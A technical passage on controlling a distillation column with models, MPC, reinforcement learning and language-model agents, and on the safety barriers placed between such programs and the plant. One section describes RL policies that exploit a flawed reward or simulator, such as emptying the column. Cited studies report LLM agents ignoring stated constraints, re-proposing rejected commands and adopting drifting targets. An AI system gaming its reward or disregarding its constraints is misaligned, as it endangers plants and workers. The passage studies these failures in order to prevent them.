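A step test breaks the pattern. The operator puts the temperature loop in manual, raises the steam by 1 tonne an hour and waits for the column to settle. If the temperature rises by 2 °C while the feed stays constant, the cause is clear. Repeating the step upwards and downwards helps to separate its effect from a slow change in the feed. Engineers can also leave the controller on and add known movements r to the steam, so that u = −K y + r. Because r has nothing to do with the disturbances,

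g = Cov(y, r) / Cov(u, r)

Step tests take time and can spoil product. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, a review of optimisation methods, notes that the simplest way to measure a plant's sensitivities is to move each input separately and wait for steady state after each move. If the column takes four hours to settle, testing seven inputs takes at least 28 hours, and the feed has to stay steady throughout. A larger step is easier to distinguish from noise but moves the column further from its target. Physical knowledge can reduce the amount of testing. Peterson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Soesanto and co-workers combined step tests with sensitivity analysis and industrial data to fit a model of a separation vessel.

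### Testing the model and stating its range

The National Academies distinguish three tasks that project reports often treat as one. Verification determines whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation determines how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification quantifies the possible error in the model's results and the sources of that error.

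To verify a model, engineers can check that the simulated column conserves mass, reproduces a case with a known answer, and gives nearly the same result with a shorter time step. A model can pass all these checks even if its feed composition is wrong.

Engineers should validate the model against data kept out of the fitting. Plant data are almost identical from one minute to the next, so it is better to hold back whole weeks, including some with a different feed and some after the reboiler was cleaned. The test should also match how the model will be used. If the program relies on predictions two hours ahead, the model should run for two hours without receiving new measurements. It is also useful to compare the model with a forecast of "no change", which is often hard to beat on a steady column.

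The accuracy of the plant's meters limits how much model accuracy anyone can demonstrate. Brucel and colleagues aim for a simulation within one standard deviation of the variability in the measurements. They also have process experts review the model, which can expose a wrong pipe connection even when the model fits the data. In their literature survey, most articles mention accuracy but do not explain how it was evaluated. Suppliers who claim a model is accurate should therefore state which variable it predicts, how far ahead, and over what period it was tested.

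Uncertainty quantification can start with the standard rule for independent errors:

Δf² = Σ (∂f/∂x_i · Δx_i)²

The fraction of the light component that the column recovers is D·x_D / (F·z), where D and F are the light-product and feed flows and x_D and z are their light fractions. If the relative errors in D, F, x_D and z are 2.4%, 2%, 0.5% and 4%, the recovery has an error of 5.1%. A perfect feed meter would reduce this only to 4.7%, but halving the error in z would reduce it to 3.7%, so the company would do better to buy a feed analyser. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) extends this idea by attributing the uncertainty in a digital twin's forecast to individual submodels. The recovery calculation above covers only measurement errors, not the error caused by an equation missing from the model.

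This work should produce a written range of validity. For the column, it might cover feeds of 80 to 105 tonnes an hour with 44 to 52% light component, excluding start-up and flooding, with an expected error in tray temperature of 0.5 °C one hour ahead. The ranges also need checking in combination, because the test data may include high feed rates and heavy feeds but never both together. A speaker at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Engineering* (2023) said that confidence can vary even inside the range, so a single error figure may understate the error near the edges.

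Updating a parameter creates a new model that also needs validation, so the National Academies call for continual validation. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) looks to established validation methods to do this. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), whose case study is in additive manufacturing, reports that real-time checks after an update are still scarce. Frequent updates can also make the model overfit the latest data.

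Recent tests of AI with process twins often leave out mismatch between the twin and the plant. *OperAItor* (2026) used language-model agents to run a simulated reactor and distillation process, with a twin that projected the effects of each proposed action 30 minutes ahead. With one small model, GPT-5 nano, this check led to fewer plant stops than checking only whether the action could be executed. But the twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the simulation paused while the agents and checks ran. The study did not test the effect of errors in the twin or in its estimate of the plant's current state, so the benefit on a real column could be much smaller.

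### Physical equations, plant data or both

Engineers can build the model from physical equations, plant data, or both. The choice depends mainly on whether the program will be used only under conditions in which the plant has already run.

| | First-principles | Data-driven | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from | Balances, equilibrium and reaction equations | Relationships learned from measurements | Physical equations with learned parts |
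| Data needed | Enough to fit a few parameters | Many varied records, preferably with step tests | Usually in between |
| Outside past conditions | Often usable if the physics still holds | Unreliable | Depends on how far the learned part reaches |
| Typical failure | A missing effect or outdated parameter | A pattern that the old controller created | A learned part that hides a physical error |
| Use on the column | New feed or changed equipment | Estimating purity from tray temperatures | Physical balances with a learned tray efficiency |

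The National Academies recommend building a twin around data when data are abundant and cover the decisions to be made, and around a physical model when data are scarce or the twin must extrapolate. A very detailed physical model may be too slow for live decisions, so engineers can train a faster substitute, called a surrogate, on many offline runs of that model, as in Aramco's planning models. The surrogate reproduces the original model's errors, and generating enough runs to train it can take a lot of computing time.

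Hybrid models try to keep the balances while learning what the equations describe badly. In a parallel hybrid, the learned part predicts the difference between the physical model and the plant:

y = f_physical(u) + f_learned(u)

Del Rio Chanona and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a variance with each prediction, for the learned part. They set it up so that its correction tends to a constant far from the data, where the physical model then determines how the prediction changes. In a serial hybrid, the learned part supplies an uncertain quantity, such as tray efficiency, to the physical equations. The trade publication Refining India (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which engineers start with a base model of the process and add functions derived from the data to represent its unknowns.

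A physics-informed neural network puts the equations into the training instead. Training minimises

data error + λ · violation of the physical equations

If λ is too small, the network may fit the temperatures but predict that material is created or destroyed. If λ is too large, the network may satisfy equations with outdated parameters but fail to match the plant's behavior. A review cited in the 2026 distillation paper found no systematic method for balancing the two. The National Academies consider hybrids productive but also see important gaps in the theory behind them. A hybrid therefore needs the same tests as any other model, including one with the learned part switched off to show how much of the prediction depends on that part.

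### Accurate predictions and wrong decisions

Suppose a column receives u tonnes of steam an hour above some minimum. The model calculates the profit in dollars an hour as 100u − 5u², but the plant's true profit is 80u − 5u². The model's predicted profit peaks at $500 an hour when u = 10, where the slope, 100 − 10u, is zero. The plant actually earns $300 an hour at that setting, and would earn $320 at u = 8.

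To move the model's peak, an engineer needs to correct its slope. At u = 10 the plant's slope is 80 − 100 = −20, while the model's is zero. Adding −20u to the model moves its peak to 8. Subtracting the $200 error from every prediction would make the predicted profit at u = 10 exact, but the peak would stay at 10 because a constant doesn't change the slope.

| Correction | Profit curve of the corrected model | Predicted profit at u = 10 | Chosen u | Plant's profit there |
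|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100u − 5u² | $500 | 10 | $300 |
| Constant, −200 | 100u − 5u² − 200 | $300 | 10 | $300 |
| Slope, −20 | 80u − 5u² | $300 | 8 | $320 |

The second and third models are equally accurate at the point where the plant was running, but only one of them leads to the better decision. An inaccurate model can also lead to the right decision. The model 80u − 5u² + 1,000 is wrong by $1,000 everywhere, but its maximum is still at the correct value, u = 8.

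Refitting a parameter may not help either. Suppose the software keeps the 100 and adjusts b in 100u − b u² until the predicted profit matches the measured one. At u = 10 this gives b = 7, and the new model chooses about 7.1. The software measures, refits and chooses again, and u gradually settles at 6. There the model correctly predicts the $300 profit and predicts no gain from changing u. But the plant's slope is still +20, and the company earns no more than it did at u = 10. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) describes this failure, in which repeated fitting and optimising settles at a point where the measured slopes are not zero.

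Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994) treated this as a question of model adequacy, which is whether the model can have its optimum at the plant's optimum. In the example, the model can, because b = 6.25 would put its peak at 8. But matching the profit data at u = 8 requires b = 7.5, and fitting to profit alone will never give 6.25. The same difficulty appears in the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test in which the simulated plant has three reactions and the model has two. According to the modifier-adaptation review, the model fits the concentrations very well, yet refitting and optimising it misses the plant's optimum.

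Modifier adaptation leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects the optimisation problem. At each run k it replaces the cost Φ(u) and each constraint G(u) ≤ 0 with

Φ(u) + λ_Φ · (u − u_k)

G(u) + ε + λ_G · (u − u_k) ≤ 0

where ε is the plant's constraint value minus the model's at the current point u_k, and each λ is the plant's slope minus the model's. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces the approach to work by Roberts in 1978 and describes its philosophy as local corrections to an inherently incorrect model. If the repeated corrections settle, they settle at a point that meets the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum. All six variants in the review reached the optimum of the Williams-Otto reactor.

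Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, conclude that accuracy matters little for this method. What matters is a good estimate of the plant's slopes and a model whose curve bends the right way at the plant's optimum. The amount of bending affects how quickly the method gets there. With a model of 100u − c u², the slope correction gives

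u_next = u + (80 − 10u) / (2c)

With c = 5, the first step from 10 lands on 8. With c = 10, each step halves the remaining distance to 8. With c = 2, the steps overshoot, first to 5 and then to 12.5, and keep growing. Making only 40% of each calculated move prevents this, and practical schemes include such a filter.

The slopes are harder to obtain. Running the plant at u = 9 as well as 10 gives profits of $315 and $300, a slope of −$15 per tonne. The model's slope between the same points is +$5, so the correction is −$20, the correct value. But if each profit reading has a random error of $10, the estimated slope has an error of about $14 per tonne, enough to shift the chosen amount of steam by 1.4 tonnes. Averaging 25 independent readings at each point cuts that shift to about 0.3 tonnes but makes the test longer.

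Sometimes adding a constant to the model's prediction is enough. Suppose the column floods when its pressure drop reaches 65 millibars, and the model predicts a drop of 30 + 5u while the actual value is 35 + 5u. The uncorrected model puts the limit at u = 7. Adding the measured difference of 5 gives the true limit, u = 6. The plant's profit is still rising with u at that point, so 6 is also the most profitable value allowed. *Model Accuracy for Economic Optimizing Controllers* (Forbes and Marlin, 1994) studied this kind of correction, known as a bias update. Marchetti and colleagues consider it satisfactory for many industrial processes, where most of the gain comes from running at the limits.

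There is less evidence from operating plants than from simulations. The review reports five experimental applications of modifier adaptation, four at laboratory scale and one at industrial scale. Marchetti and colleagues later added a commercial fuel-cell system and a power-generating kite. They also acknowledge many industrial cases where the result depended on an accurate model, particularly when the software refits parameters before optimising.

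An acceptance test for an online model should therefore check its decisions as well as its accuracy. According to the refining journal PTQ (2026), KBC's scheme measures model accuracy separately from plant performance, such as energy use and throughput. On the column, engineers can make a small, reversible move in the direction the model recommends and measure whether profit rises. In the example, a move from 10 to 9 would earn another $15 an hour, although the model with the constant correction predicts a loss of $5.

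## Choosing and building the method that decides

A model predicts the result of an action, but something still has to choose the action. An engineer can use the model directly in an optimisation, train a policy on it by trial and error, or have a language-model agent propose commands. Controlling the bottom level of the distillation column is a simple enough problem to try all three.

The program sets the bottom-product flow u once a minute. Let h be the level in metres above the middle of its allowed band, and suppose the 30% and 70% limits lie 1 m below and above the middle. As before, the base of the column has a cross-section of 3 m² and receives about 1 m³ of liquid a minute. The program has to keep h between −1 and 1 while changing u as gently as possible.

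### Planning with an explicit model

For MPC, engineers write this task as an optimisation over the next N minutes:

minimise Σ [ q · h_(k+1)² + r · (u_k − u_(k−1))² ], summed over k = 0 … N−1

subject to

h_(k+1) = h_k + (F_in,k − u_k) / 3

−1 ≤ h_(k+1) ≤ 1

0.9 F̂ ≤ u_k ≤ 1.1 F̂

In the objective, q sets how heavily to penalize a level away from the middle of its band, and r how heavily to penalize changes in the flow. The model is the liquid balance, with F_in the inflow. The constraints keep the level in its band and the flow within 10% of F̂, the value estimated from the feed rate. Because the objective is quadratic and everything else is linear, the problem has a single best answer, which a solver finds in milliseconds for one flow.

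Suppose the inflow jumps from 1.00 to 1.08 m³ a minute. If the outflow stays at 1.00, the level reaches its upper limit in 37.5 minutes. If the outflow instead rises at a constant rate, it can take 75 minutes to reach 1.08 without the level exceeding the limit, which means the outflow changes by about 0.1% a minute. An MPC with a large r and a very small q would produce a similar plan. In practice, engineers set q higher so that the level returns towards the middle and leaves room for the next disturbance.

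The horizon N has to be long enough for the prediction to include the problem. With N = 10 and q = 0, the predicted level rises by only 0.27 m, so the optimal plan is to do nothing. The controller starts to act after about 27 minutes, when the limit comes within the horizon. That leaves at most 20 minutes for a ramp that could have been spread over 75.

The plan also assumes that the inflow will stay at 1.08. If it fell back to 1.00 after ten minutes, a controller that carried out the whole plan would keep raising the outflow to 1.08 and then drain the column at 1.6 m an hour. MPC therefore sends only the first move, measures the level a minute later and solves the problem again. The calculation still needs the later moves, because the best first move depends on how much room the controller will have afterwards.

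A state estimator like the one described earlier also uses each new measurement to correct the model. If the level rises 1 cm more in a minute than predicted, about 0.03 m³ more liquid has probably arrived than the model assumed, and the controller can raise its inflow estimate.

Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint. If the inflow jumps to 1.2 and the outflow may not exceed 1.1, the level will leave its band within half an hour whatever the program does. Engineers prepare for this by softening the level limit while keeping the flow limits hard. They replace h ≤ 1 with h ≤ 1 + s and heavily penalize the overshoot s, so the solver returns the least bad plan instead of an error.

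Larger MPC problems take longer to solve. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes shortening the horizon and using a linear model as ways to keep MPC computable. A shorter horizon can cause the late reaction described above, and a linear model loses accuracy as the column moves away from the conditions it was fitted to.

Real-time optimisation solves a slower problem, without the minute-by-minute dynamics:

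minimise over u: J(x, u, d)

subject to f(x, u, d) = 0 and g(x, u, d) ≤ 0

J is the running cost, x is the condition the plant settles into, u is the set of targets to choose, and d is the set of factors nobody on the unit can choose, such as prices and feed composition. f is the steady-state model, and g contains the limits. The bottom level does not affect running cost at steady state, so there is nothing to optimise for it here. The optimiser works a layer higher, on the steam, which determines how much liquid reaches the base.

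In the earlier flooding example, the limit on pressure drop held the column at 6 tonnes of steam an hour, where profit was still rising by $20 per extra tonne. Raising the limit by one millibar would allow another 0.2 tonnes an hour, which is worth about $4 an hour. Solvers calculate this value, called the Lagrange multiplier, for every limit that restricts the plant. Engineers can use it to judge whether cleaning the trays would pay.

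### Learning a policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces the repeated optimisation with a rule learned in advance. The state s is what the program can measure when it decides: here the level, feed rate, steam flow and present outflow. The action a is the change it makes, say −2%, −1%, 0, +1% or +2% of the flow. The reward scores each minute, and engineers can use the MPC objective with its sign reversed:

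reward = −(q · h² + r · Δu²), with a further penalty if the level leaves its band

The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards minute by minute. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, plays much the same part as the MPC horizon. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 75 minutes ahead keeps 47% of its weight. With γ = 0.9 it keeps 0.04%, and training will favour a policy that lets the column fill slowly.

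*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) divides the algorithms into value-based, policy-based and actor-critic methods. Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Policy-based methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods do both. The classic value-based update after each step is

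Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ reward + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the next state and α the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for "+1%" in some state is −10. The program tries it, scores −0.2, and reaches a state whose best estimate is −9. With γ = 0.99 the new evidence is −0.2 − 8.91 = −9.11, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from −10 to −9.91.

The program needs many such steps. If engineers divide the level into 40 intervals and the other three measurements into 20 each, there are 320,000 states and 1.6 million state-action pairs. At one decision a minute, a plant would need three years to try each pair once, including the dangerous ones. Engineers therefore train on a simulator and replace the table with a function, often a neural network, that applies what it has learned about one state to similar ones. According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*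 (2024), reinforcement learning does most of its computation offline. On the plant, running the policy only requires evaluating the function.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) applies the procedure to a high-purity distillation column. A linear model of the column generated the training episodes, but the finished controller did not use it. To speed up learning, training covered only pairs of purity setpoints that made sense in practice. Given setpoints outside that range, the controller drives its output to the limit and incurs large penalties. A company using the controller would have to prevent operators from entering such setpoints.

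Training time is hard to predict. *Soft Sensors and Process Control* suggests limiting how many valves or setpoints the program adjusts, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with their number. It recommends MPC for problems that a linear model represents adequately and reinforcement learning for strongly nonlinear ones. The level balance is linear, so MPC would be the recommended choice for the column level.

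### Policies that exploit the reward or the simulator

Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score in the simulator, even if it would be useless or dangerous on the plant. Suppose good control typically loses 0.2 points per minute, an episode lasts eight hours, and it ends early with a penalty of 50 points if the level reaches an alarm. Without discounting, careful control loses 96 points over the whole episode. A policy that empties the column at once loses little more than 50, so training will lead to that policy because the engineer set the penalty too low to deter it.

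Errors in the simulator have similar effects. Suppose the simulated level stops at zero while the simulated pump goes on delivering its full flow. If the reward penalizes leaving the band only once, the best policy may be to hold a high flow and earn the reward for steadiness. On the plant, the pump would run dry. A less obvious error is to end every simulated feed disturbance within half an hour. An 8% increase then never fills the column to its limit, and training produces a policy that waits. On the plant, that policy would respond late to a lasting increase.

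MPC can also exploit model errors, as the steam example in the previous section showed, but an engineer can inspect the equation responsible. With a learned policy, she has to look for signs of such exploitation in its behaviour. Varying the column dimensions, delays, sensor errors and disturbances between training episodes helps, because a trick that depends on one value then no longer raises the score. She can also run the finished policy on a second simulator that other people built, and study the best-scoring episodes as carefully as the worst.

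### Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) in 2018 to reduce the number of trials. They presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), using a model of a plant that makes a raw material for paints and adhesives. A follow-up, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), explains that a typical chemical process has so many units that the numbers of states and actions become very large, so ordinary reinforcement learning needs a vast number of samples.

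The method factorises the action. With five possible moves for each of ten valves, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions to compare. A factorial policy treats each valve separately once it has the state:

π(a₁, …, a₁₀ | s) = π₁(a₁|s) · π₂(a₂|s) · … · π₁₀(a₁₀|s)

Factorising leaves only 50 moves to score. It probably makes learning harder where two valves have to move together, as steam and reflux do on a column, because the program no longer scores each combination. It doesn't help with the bottom-level problem, which has only one output.

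The kernel measures how similar two states are. A common choice is

k(s, s′) = exp( −‖s − s′‖² / 2σ² )

and the program predicts the value of an action from all the states it has already visited, weighted by their similarity to the present one. Suppose σ corresponds to 5 percentage points of level. What the program learned at 50% then counts with a weight of 0.92 at 52% and 0.01 at 65%. One trial therefore informs a whole neighbourhood of states. Kernel calculations grow with the amount of data and the number of sensors, so the 2020 version uses a fast approximation.

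Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy can move in one update. In simplified form,

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( η · A(s, a) )

where A is the estimated advantage of an action over the policy's average and η sets the step size. Suppose "hold" and "raise" start at 50% each, and a noisy batch of data suggests that raising is better by 1 point. With η = 0.5, the probability of raising goes up to 62%. If the next batch suggests the opposite, it returns to 50%. A method that always takes the higher estimate would have switched completely from one action to the other and back. Because errors from successive batches partly cancel, learning can remain stable with few samples.

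Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* claims that FKDPP needs fewer trials than general reinforcement learning. However, the number of trials in a successful run can be misleading, because engineers may have made many unsuccessful runs first. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which uses the same simulated vinyl acetate process, points out that much of the set-up time goes on trial-and-error tuning. It proposes an update rule meant to keep improving the policy even when the parameters are badly chosen.

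According to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*, the developers tried FKDPP on a control training system in 2019 and on a simulator of an entire plant in April 2020 before using it on the working distillation column now owned by ENEOS Materials. Learning in fewer trials does not correct a bad reward, and Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop the method at the Nara Institute, considers reward design the key to success. In the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), he attributes the controller's reliability to the process-control knowledge built into its reward.

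### How language-model agents form a command

A level controller cannot compensate for some faults. Suppose the bottom pump wears until it can deliver at most 0.95 m³ a minute, while 1.00 m³ flows in. The level then rises at least 1 m an hour, whatever flow setpoint the controller writes. Someone has to start the standby pump or cut the feed, using information from drawings, procedures and interlock lists. Researchers are building language-model agents for such decisions.

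In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), conventional software compares measurements and alarms with their normal ranges, such as three standard deviations around the mean. It then passes on a named fault, such as a degraded pump. The study took this diagnosis as given, so it did not test the agents on a flood of alarms with several possible causes.

The plant documents go into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about which pump serves which line, what can isolate the pump and which interlock can stop it. Fixed queries retrieve the part of the graph around the fault. A text search for "high level" might find the pump's manual but miss the interlock that prevents the standby pump from starting, whereas the graph links the pump to that interlock.

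One language model then selects a safe operating state to aim for, and another turns that choice into commands in a fixed format, such as opening a named valve to 30%. A simulation and a set of rules check the commands before any of them reaches the plant. If they fail, the reason goes into the next prompt. With small changes of notation, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the proposal step as

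p = Φ( x, f, R(K, x, f), e )

a ~ π_θ( · | p )

The prompt p combines the plant state x, the fault f, the facts R retrieved from the knowledge graph K, and the feedback e from rejected attempts. The symbol ~ means the model draws the command a from a probability distribution. For the worn pump, the prompt would contain the rising level, the standby pump's name and starting conditions, and the lowest feed rate the column tolerates.

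*From Detection to Action* tested the agents on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks. GPT-4.1-mini completed all 60 runs, and GPT-4o-mini completed 51. All nine failures occurred under two of the simulated faults. With a degraded pump, GPT-4o-mini often started the main pump even though the chosen operating state excluded it. With a faulty sensor, it took a bypass route while the normal route was still usable. Neither model left out a necessary device. A perfect score in 60 runs is weak evidence of reliability. If the runs were independent and represented the plant's faults, the true failure rate could be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level, and it would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

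Agents also make physics errors. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models control two small heaters, one cooled by a fan. In one case a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In others it ignored heat losses or calculated 30 seconds of heating in a single step. The model's predicted temperature was 0.1 °C above the correct equation's result after 3 seconds and 3.3 °C above it after 30.

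Feedback from a checker does not always help. In a route-finding test in the same study, models often proposed paths that the checker had already rejected, despite instructions to avoid them. In *OperAItor*, the simulated reactor and column described earlier, two models kept proposing more reflux while the drum that supplies it was draining.

A language model's answer may also arrive too late. On the real heaters, the models took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, while the temperatures kept changing. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) points out that a model's output is based on measurements taken before the calculation began and stays in effect until the next call. With a 34-second answer and five minutes between calls, the column's setpoint can be based on measurements more than five and a half minutes old. In that time, an 8% rise in inflow moves the level a harmless 15 cm, but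 a complete stop in outflow raises it almost 1.9 m, past the limit.

Better models and training reduce these errors. Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, asked models to switch a heater on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C. GPT-3.5 gave the right command 60% of the time, and 85% after a second agent checked its answers and a third prompted it again. GPT-4o scored 99.6% without these agents and 99.8% with them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that further training on control examples increased the share of correct commands. These models are old, so their error rates probably overstate those of current ones, but a thermostat performs the heater task without errors and costs far less.

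### Comparing the methods

The table compares typical versions of each method.

| | MPC and real-time optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Part of the calculation, though some may need softening | Penalties discourage violations but do not prevent them | The prompt states them, and the model may ignore them |
| Data needed | A process model, from physics or step tests | A simulator and many training episodes | Accurate plant documents and fault descriptions |
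| Explanation | Engineers can trace a move to a limit, a price or the model | Engineers have to vary the inputs and watch the output | Readable reasons, which may not be the real cause of the command |
| Computing time on the plant | Milliseconds for a small linear problem, much longer for a large nonlinear one | Usually milliseconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Testing | Model, limits and solver separately | Repeatable once training stops, but over a very large range of states | Repeated runs of each case, because answers vary |

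Constraint handling matters most when the program writes to the plant. Engineers can put any of these methods behind separate limits, but a controller that often runs into those limits will perform poorly even if it does no damage. For an agent, preparing the documents is likely to be the largest expense. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call the knowledge graph the dominant cost of deployment and add that people still have to review the information that software extracts from safety-critical documents.

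Engineers can also combine the methods. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) cites systems in which a learned policy adds a correction to an existing controller, and others in which MPC is the policy and learning adjusts its parameters. On the column, a learned correction of at most 2% of the flow could compensate for a pattern that the MPC model does not capture. Engineers could then compare results with the correction on and off.

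### Results of direct comparisons

Few studies test reinforcement learning and MPC on the same problem, and many of those are outside process plants. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists comparisons on power systems, buildings, greenhouses, cruise control and racing, along with one by Oh (2024) on chemical and biological processes.

One of the closer comparisons between reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) involves a plant that supplies chilled water to a district. In *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (2023), both methods cut energy cost by about 17% compared with a rule-based controller over a simulated week. Reinforcement learning needed far less computing time during operation. However, MPC received perfect forecasts of the disturbances, while the learned policy had to predict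 them implicitly. The study also did not determine how much worse MPC would perform if its model did not match the plant, so the two methods may not perform equally well on a real plant.

In many of these comparisons, the better method appears to depend on how closely the model matches the plant. Schulte and colleagues cite a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control in which reinforcement learning beat MPC when the model error was large and performed about the same when it was small. In a 2017 study of a pendulum on a cart, nonlinear MPC was better as long as engineers could identify the system's parameters, but reinforcement learning overtook it once the model error passed a certain level. If a few days of step tests would fix the model, they are probably cheaper than switching to reinforcement learning.

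Language models have done worse at routine control. On the real heaters of the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 had an average temperature error of 1.03 °C, compared with 0.76 °C for a PID controller. On the simulated heaters, the errors were 0.62 °C for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 °C for PID, even though the simulation paused while GPT-3.5 ran. Vyas and Mercangöz call the performance similar to PID, but GPT-3.5's error in simulation was about three times as large.

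Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, ran a similar contest on a standard simulated distillation column. Linear MPC held two product purities, either at fixed targets or at targets that the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised every five minutes. The study measured the accumulated deviation from specification and compared the 95th percentiles, so the figures describe the bad runs:

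| Task | MPC with fixed targets | MPC with targets from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the column to specification from unusual conditions | 162 | 59 |
| Holding specification against feed disturbances | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The agent was nearly three times better at reaching specification and about ten times worse at holding the column steady. In 6 of 10 runs at one operating point, it accepted the drifting purity as its new target and let the column drift away from specification. Adding one line to the prompt prevented this in ten further runs. The advantage at reaching specification is less certain than it looks, because only 33 of 800 such runs finished with a second language model, and the comparison did not include a nonlinear MPC, which might also have coped with the unusual conditions. Rosenthal recommends MPC as the default for holding a column steady, and an agent only where the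 targets need replanning.

### When to leave the existing control alone

A better-tuned ordinary controller may already be good enough. For the column level, consider the proportional controller

u = 1 + 0.1 · h

which takes one multiplication and one addition. After the inflow rises to 1.08, the outflow follows with a time constant of 30 minutes and the level settles 0.8 m above the middle, still inside its band. The flow changes by at most 0.27% a minute, compared with 0.11% for the 75-minute ramp. If the next unit cannot tell the difference, MPC has nothing to add. If it can, the company can estimate the value of the gentler flow before it pays for anything.

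Schulte and colleagues propose a test for whether reinforcement learning could improve on MPC, which requires no training. It simulates an ordinary MPC and an "oracle" MPC that knows every future disturbance, and computes the average relative saving:

κ = average of ( 1 − cost of oracle / cost of ordinary MPC )

If the cost is 100 with the ordinary controller and 97 with the oracle, κ is 0.03. Even perfect knowledge would save only 3%, so the company should keep MPC. If κ is 0.4, the company should next check whether the model's errors depend on anything the controller can measure. A policy can learn to anticipate feed changes that follow the cycle of an upstream unit, but not random ones. On the study's benchmarks, the test reliably identified problems where reinforcement learning brought no measurable improvement, up to 21 times faster than trying it. Passing the test does not prove that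 reinforcement learning will help. For the column, an engineer could also add the upstream cycle to the MPC forecast, which is likely to take less work than training a policy.

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues lists three cases where another method is a better choice than an agent: rules already cover the problem, the process needs a reaction within milliseconds, or the possible faults are few enough for fixed responses. For example, starting the standby pump when the main pump fails takes only a rule, not a language model. An agent becomes worth testing when the standby pump is out for repair, the feed tank is nearly full, and the procedures do not cover both problems at once.

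## Limiting what the system can do to the plant

An optimiser with a wrong model, a policy trained on a flawed reward and a language model that misreads a drawing can all send a harmful command. Engineers therefore put barriers between the program and the plant. In order from the program to the plant, the barriers are limits on each command, a list of permitted actions, a predictive safety filter, a fallback controller, alarms and the safety instrumented system. They protect the plant well only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

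### Limits on commands and permitted actions

The simplest barrier clips every command to an allowed range. For the program that controls the column's bottom level, engineers could enforce the 10% limit on the outflow u separately and add a limit on each one-minute change:

0.9 F̂ ≤ u_k ≤ 1.1 F̂  and  |u_k − u_(k−1)| ≤ 0.01

Suppose the true inflow is 1.00 m³/min and a corrupted reading makes the program command zero outflow. If the error lasts one minute, the outflow falls by only 1%. If it persists, the outflow falls to 0.90 m³/min over ten minutes and stays there, and the level takes about 35 minutes to rise 1 m from the middle of its band to the upper limit. Without the rate limit, this would take 30 minutes. Because the rate limit adds only about five minutes when an error persists, it helps mainly against brief errors, and the size limit is the main protection against lasting ones.

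Neither limit stops a command that is within range but changes a setpoint in the wrong direction. In one simulated run in *OperAItor*, the reflux drum was leaking and a language-model agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The new setpoint was within the permitted range, but the level controller then drew off more liquid. The plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 when no agent intervened.

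A limit can also do harm if its input is wrong. If the feed meter reads 20% low, F̂ is 0.80 and the outflow can't exceed 0.88, so the level rises regardless of the program's output. The software should check the feed meter against the other flows before using F̂.

A list of permitted actions restricts what the program may do in each operating mode. The level program might write its setpoint during steady running, only display advice during start-up, and do nothing after a trip. The agents in *OperAItor* may change certain setpoints, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations, but they can't retune controllers, move trip limits or bypass the safety system. Engineers can back up the list with interlocks. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes interlocks that block a hazardous action whether an operator or the control system initiates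 it.

Such a list catches actions that are reasonable in one mode and dangerous in another. It depends on software recognising the mode, which is hardest when the mode is just changing. For example, the software may still classify a column in the first minutes of flooding as running steadily.

### A predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter uses a model to check where a command would lead. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it finds the nearest safe one:

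minimise ‖u₀ − u_AI‖² over u₀ … u_(N−1)

subject to

x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k), starting from the present state x₀

x_k within the safety limits and u_k within the command limits

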